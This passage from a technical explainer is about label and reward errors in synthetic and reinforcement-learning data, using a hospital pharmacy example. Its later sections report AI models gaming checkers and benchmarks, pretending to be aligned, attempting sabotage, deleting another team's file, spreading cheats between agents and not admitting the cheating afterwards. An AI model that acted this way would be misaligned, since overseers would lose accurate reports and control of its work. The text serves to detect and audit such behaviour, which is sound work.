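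Shumailov and colleagues say it is unclear how to track model-written text across the internet at scale, and suggest that developers coordinate to share information about its origin. A hospital that generates its own data can track the data's origin much more easily by saving the model version, prompt, sampling settings and checker version with each item.

The team has to keep the rejected items, or at least count them, to calculate acceptance rates by category. Acceptance rates of 90% for ordinary questions and 20% for dialysis questions would reveal the problem before the team trains the next model. A pharmacist should then read a sample of the rejected dialysis answers, because the rates alone would not show whether the model or the checker was wrong.

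Finally, the team should test every generation on the same real examples of rare cases, withheld from training and from the prompts used to generate data. A general test of 1,000 questions would include only about ten on dialysis, so a fall in accuracy from 80% to 60% on those questions would change only two answers. With 200 dialysis questions, the same fall would change 40. The team should also count how often the model writes about dialysis without being told to. A model might answer every dialysis question correctly and still leave the subject out of its successor's training data, just as the image generators could reconstruct glasses but rarely drew them.

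## Errors in rewards and labels produced during training

A dialysis answer that reaches the training data also needs a correct label. Accuracy, the fourth York property, is fairly easy to measure in a stored data set. The road-sign developers could estimate the error rate by checking the labels on 500 random pictures, and the rate would stay the same until someone edited the collection. In reinforcement learning, a reward model, an automatic checker or the learner itself labels each new answer. Training then makes highly rated answers more common, including those rated highly by mistake.

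### How a small error rate grows

At the start of reinforcement learning, the hospital's pharmacy model correctly answers half of the questions about single drugs, but only one in 1,000 of those about drug interactions. Suppose the checker accepts every right answer and also 1% of the wrong ones, perhaps because they are vague enough to match almost any answer key. If there are equal numbers of the two kinds of question, only 0.75% of the checker's labels are wrong.

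Now suppose training continues until the model writes only answers that the checker accepts, in the same proportions as before. Then 99% of its answers about single drugs are right. Among its answers about interactions, wrongly accepted ones were ten times as common as right ones at the start, so 91% are now wrong. Overall, the share of wrong labels has risen from 0.75% to 46%, although the checker has not changed.

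An audit before training would have measured the 0.75% correctly, but that figure describes the initial model's answers. The team would learn more by checking only the accepted answers, separately for each topic. In this example, that check gives error rates of 1% and 91% before training starts.

Reward models give graded scores, but selection has a similar effect on them. Suppose each score is the answer's true quality plus an independent random error, and both follow bell curves centred on zero. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, show that answers with a score of s then have an average true quality of

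s · Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error)).

If quality has a variance of 1 and the error has a variance of 0.25, answers that score 3 have an average quality of 2.4. The errors average zero over a random sample of answers, but 0.6 among answers with that score. This is the optimizer's curse again, applied to answers instead of policies.

### When the true reward falls

Under those assumptions, quality keeps rising with the score, but more slowly. Gao and colleagues found that in practice quality eventually falls. Measuring this with human judges would have required too many judgements, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used 90% of the pairs to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, using either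 reinforcement learning or best-of-N sampling, and scored the results with the gold model.

The proxy score kept climbing, while the gold score rose and then declined. If d is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the initial one, the gold score R follows

- R = d(α − βd) for best-of-N;
- R = d(α − β · ln d) for reinforcement learning, except very close to d = 0.

Here α and β depend on the proxy. If α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, the gold score under best-of-N peaks at 1.0 when d = 2, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 150 answers. It is back to zero when d = 4, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 24 million. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to N = 60,000.

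They attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the labelled pairs, the proxy may keep rewarding length even when added length no longer improves the answer.

More comparisons produced better gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000, the proxies were barely better than chance. Four passes over the same comparisons gave no improvement over one, while four times as many comparisons helped substantially. A penalty for departing from the initial model did not raise the gold score at a given distance from that model. It only made the score stop improving earlier in training, though the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

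*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that the 2022 experiments produced no explicit law for the number of comparisons, so a team cannot use them to calculate how many comparisons it needs for a planned amount of training. The gold model also cannot reveal cases where human labels don't reflect what people want.

### Refreshing the reward model

Developers can periodically collect new comparisons on the current model's answers and train a new reward model on them. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning predicts a large benefit from this. If the team divides the total distance equally among k reward models, the gold score is β · d · ln k higher than with a single reward model, and the peak is k times as high and k times as far from the start. This assumes that every new reward model is as good as the first and that distances add up from round to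 round. The researchers expect the formula to fail when the rounds are too short.

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that one reward model is not enough, because a model trained on the first policy's answers is accurate on those but inaccurate on a later policy's. Because of this shift, standard RLHF may never reach the best policy, even with unlimited data. The paper proposes correcting for the shift and repeatedly retraining the reward model on existing comparisons. This method reached a higher final reward than standard training, which stagnated.

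That result is encouraging for teams that cannot afford new labels. But like importance weighting, the correction cannot help with answers unlike any in the old data, such as answers that cite invented guidelines.

In *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026), the reward model and the policy improve together, with the reward model updated on the policy's rollouts. This makes the reward model's data more relevant to the current policy, but the labels are not necessarily more accurate, because a reward model that learns from its own scores has no independent check on their errors.

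Some of the methods reviewed in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) could help decide which answers people should read. One penalises answers whose reward is uncertain, and another checks whether a new answer resembles those in the reward model's training data. A hospital could send a pharmacist the answers least like the training data and a random sample of the rest, since a reward model can also score an answer wrongly with high confidence when it resembles the training data. Reporting how often the reward model agrees with pharmacists at each stage of training would show whether its accuracy was falling.

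### Checkers that a model can exploit

An automatic checker, such as a set of tests for a computer program, is less vague than a learned reward. But it checks only what its designers thought to test, so a model can pass by exploiting a gap. GRPO can reinforce this quickly, because one successful cheat among 16 attempts gets the same large advantage as one right answer would.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), Anthropic gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat, then trained it in coding environments from Anthropic's real training runs. The model learned to cheat, and also started cooperating with malicious users, pretending to be aligned and attempting sabotage. Ordinary safety training on chat-style prompts fixed its behaviour in chats, but the problems persisted when it worked as an agent.

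Three measures worked: preventing the cheating, making the safety training more varied, and telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting. The third removed the wider misbehaviour even though the model still learned to cheat. The wrong labels stayed in the data, but the instructions changed what the model learned from them. According to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), another Anthropic study in August 2026 also found that cheating learned in training led to more serious misbehaviour.

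Cheating can spread without any training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. When the agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before seeing anyone else's work. After seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Rejecting the cheat gave limited protection, since 34% still cheated after an AI reviewer rejected it. On a new problem with an empty record, the cheating rate was 70% among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat and 32% among those that had seen an empty record.

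When a team lets agents build on one another's work, a single exploit can contaminate many rollouts. The team should keep rejected rollouts for auditors but hide them from the agents.

Current models differ widely in how often they cheat. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which tests agents on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test as having 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with each variant repeated five times. In one example, an agent had to free up space in a shared store and deleted a large file that another team was using. The table shows the share of runs with cheating, averaged over the scenarios.

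| Model | Cheating rate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | Gray Swan |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% | Gray Swan |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each | InternetUA |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | Gray Swan |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | Gray Swan |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | InternetUA |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | InternetUA |

A model that cheats in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24 also averages 0.8%, so a low average does not rule out frequent cheating in a particular scenario. The rates describe finished models, so a low rate does not prove that the training labels were accurate. The developer may have found the exploits late and trained the model to stop using them.

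### Labels by majority vote

Without a checker, a learner can answer each question several times and treat its most common answer as correct. Suppose the right answer is the most common one on 70 questions out of 100, where the learner gives it 60% of the time. On the other 30, the learner gives the right answer 20% of the time and one particular wrong answer more often. Its accuracy starts at 48%. If training on agreement makes the learner always give its most common answer, accuracy rises to 70%, but on the other 30 questions the chance that 16 attempts include a right answer falls from 97% to zero.

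*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that rewarding the most likely answer drives its probability towards 1, whether or not it is right. More exploration only partly helps. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) proves that exploration preserves the order of the answers' probabilities if it treats all answers alike. Such exploration can keep a right answer among the samples, but it cannot correct a wrong majority answer.

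*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) measured how accurate a model's labels are when the model also writes the questions. One copy of the model, the Challenger, earns a reward for questions that the other copy, the Solver, answers inconsistently. In each round the Challenger writes 8,000 mathematics questions and the Solver answers each one ten times. The program keeps a question if between three and seven of the answers agree, and uses the most common answer as its label.

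The researchers checked the labels on 200 questions from each of the first three rounds against GPT-4o's answers. The labels were 79% accurate in the first round, 69% in the second and 63% in the third. With samples of this size, the overall fall is too large to be chance, though the drop from the second round to the third could be. The questions also got harder, as the first-round Solver scored 59% on first-round questions and 47% on third-round questions. But the researchers assumed that GPT-4o was always right, and if it made more mistakes on harder questions, the true fall in accuracy may have been different.

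The 4-billion-parameter model's average in mathematics rose from 42.6 to 49.1 over the same three rounds in which label accuracy declined, then fell to 46.5 in the fourth. A model with 0.6 billion parameters peaked after one round. Huang and colleagues call the declining label accuracy a potential bottleneck, but the timing alone does not prove that it caused the lower scores. Their abstract gives the 4-billion-parameter model's gain as 6.49 points, while the main results table implies 7.36.

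In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on existing questions and compared majority-vote labels with true ones. Each majority-vote label came from 32 answers to the question. On two sets of mathematics problems, these labels worked about as well as the true ones. On DAPO, a harder collection of 17,398 problems, performance with majority-vote labels peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while performance with true labels kept improving gradually.

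When the model collapsed, its reward for agreeing with itself suddenly jumped. It had started writing almost random text followed by the same final answer to nearly every question. This maximizes the reward, because identical answers always agree. A team that watched only the training reward would have mistaken the collapse for an improvement.

Tests on other subjects may miss the problem too. In *Co-rewarding* (2025), a model trained by majority vote also collapsed into consistent wrong answers in mathematics, but its scores on programming and general-knowledge tests stayed about the same.

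Shafayat and colleagues tested three remedies. True labels for 1% of the problems, about 174, were enough to show when to stop training. Training on the easiest third of the problems prevented the collapse for three passes over the data, even when they judged difficulty by how strongly the model's answers agreed. They also had the initial model vote on every question before training and kept those labels fixed, which was stable and performed about as well as using fresh votes.

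The fixed labels suit an assurance case especially well because they are a stored data set. A pharmacist could check a sample before training, and the estimated error rate would still hold when training ended. Labels would still be wrong wherever the majority answer was wrong, so the team would have to correct or remove the ones it found.

### Traits hidden in correct data

Data can also pass on a trait of the model that wrote it, even if every item looks correct. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect, called subliminal learning, in 2025. They instructed a teacher model to love cats and then had it continue lists of random numbers. They removed everything except numbers and separators and trained a student model on what remained. The student never saw the instruction, but it sometimes named cats when asked about its favourite animal. Cloud and colleagues did not find the effect when the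 teacher and student came from different base models.

One hypothesis is that a model's weights link unrelated tokens, so that making certain numbers more likely also makes "cat" more likely. This would help explain why a shared base model matters, since a different model would have different links. In synthetic self-training, the teacher and student usually share a base model.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that subliminal learning is fragile. LoRA fine-tunes a model by training a small addition to its weights and leaving the originals unchanged. Its rank sets how complex that addition can be. For a Qwen model whose teacher favored wolves, the share of answers mentioning wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4% at rank 32, but was 1.0% at rank 2 and 10.3% at rank 512. The effect disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights.

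The share also depended on the system prompt (the standing instructions placed before a conversation). At rank 32, it fell from 50.4% to 12.9% when the test used no system prompt instead of the one from training. With a different system prompt in both training and testing, it reached 97.9% at rank 8.

These results make accidental transmission less worrying in general but do not rule it out for the hospital. LoRA is common, and a team may well use the same system prompt in training and deployment. Nief and colleagues worked with open-weight models, but the original study also found the effect in OpenAI models, whose fine-tuning procedure is not public. The hospital should test the student's behaviour under the system prompt from training, because a pharmacist could read every number in the data without finding the trait.

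### What an audit of rollouts can rule out

Measured pass rates can depend heavily on how test runs are reviewed. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) individually audited 1,518 recorded attempts by 22 models at 23 cybersecurity tasks. With ordinary instructions, 37.1% of the successes involved cheating, and counting only honest solutions lowered the average pass rate from 41.5% to 26.1%. Explicit warnings reduced cheating overall but did not eliminate it, and four models cheated more when warned.

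Kouremetis contrasts this with two earlier audits, which found cheating in 0.3% of the logs from the benchmark Cybench and in 3.4% of successful attempts. The figures are not directly comparable, because the models differed and one audit counted all logs while the other counted only successes. Kouremetis also notes that Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which describes the model and its tests, reported a pass rate near 100% on Cybench without a cheating audit.

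The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates of 9.1% for Claude 4.7 Opus and between 11.4% and 14.1% for three GPT models, based on 475 cybersecurity runs per model. Most models did not acknowledge the cheating afterwards, so asking a model whether it cheated is a poor substitute for reading the log.

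To support a claim about training labels, a team has to read a random sample of training rollouts. Suppose its reviewers read 300 and find no exploits. By the zero-failure bound, the team can say with 95% confidence that exploits make up less than about 1% of the log. A log of 10 million rollouts could still contain nearly 100,000 exploits. If the reviewers recognise only half of the exploits they read, the limit doubles to about 2%. If they cannot recognise a kind of exploit at all, reading more rollouts will not reveal it.

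A random sample is also likely to miss exploits concentrated in one environment. If one of 1,000 equally used training environments has a faulty checker, 300 random rollouts have only a 26% chance of including that environment. Reading 30 rollouts from every environment would find an exploit with 96% probability if it appears in a tenth of the faulty environment's rollouts. That is 30,000 rollouts, so a team might first run an automated search, then have people read the rollouts it flags and a random sample of the rest.

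Sampling by reward can save far more work. In the pharmacy example, reviewers would find about three wrongly accepted answers among 300 random answers about interactions, but about 27 among 30 that the checker accepted. Reviewers should therefore concentrate on high-scoring answers to questions that the model usually gets wrong. They also need a random sample to estimate the overall error rate, unless they correct for the uneven sampling.

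The timing of the sample matters because exploits become more common as training continues. If exploits make up 0.5% of rollouts, a sample of 300 has a 22% chance of containing none. If training then doubles the odds of an exploit every 100 steps, exploits make up about 84% of rollouts after 1,000 steps. The team therefore has to repeat the audit throughout training, and sooner if the reward jumps.

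Fixing the checker after reviewers find an exploit does not correct the current policy, which has already learned from the wrong labels. The team can rescore its stored rollouts with the corrected checker to find when the exploit first earned a reward, then resume training from a version of the policy saved before that point.
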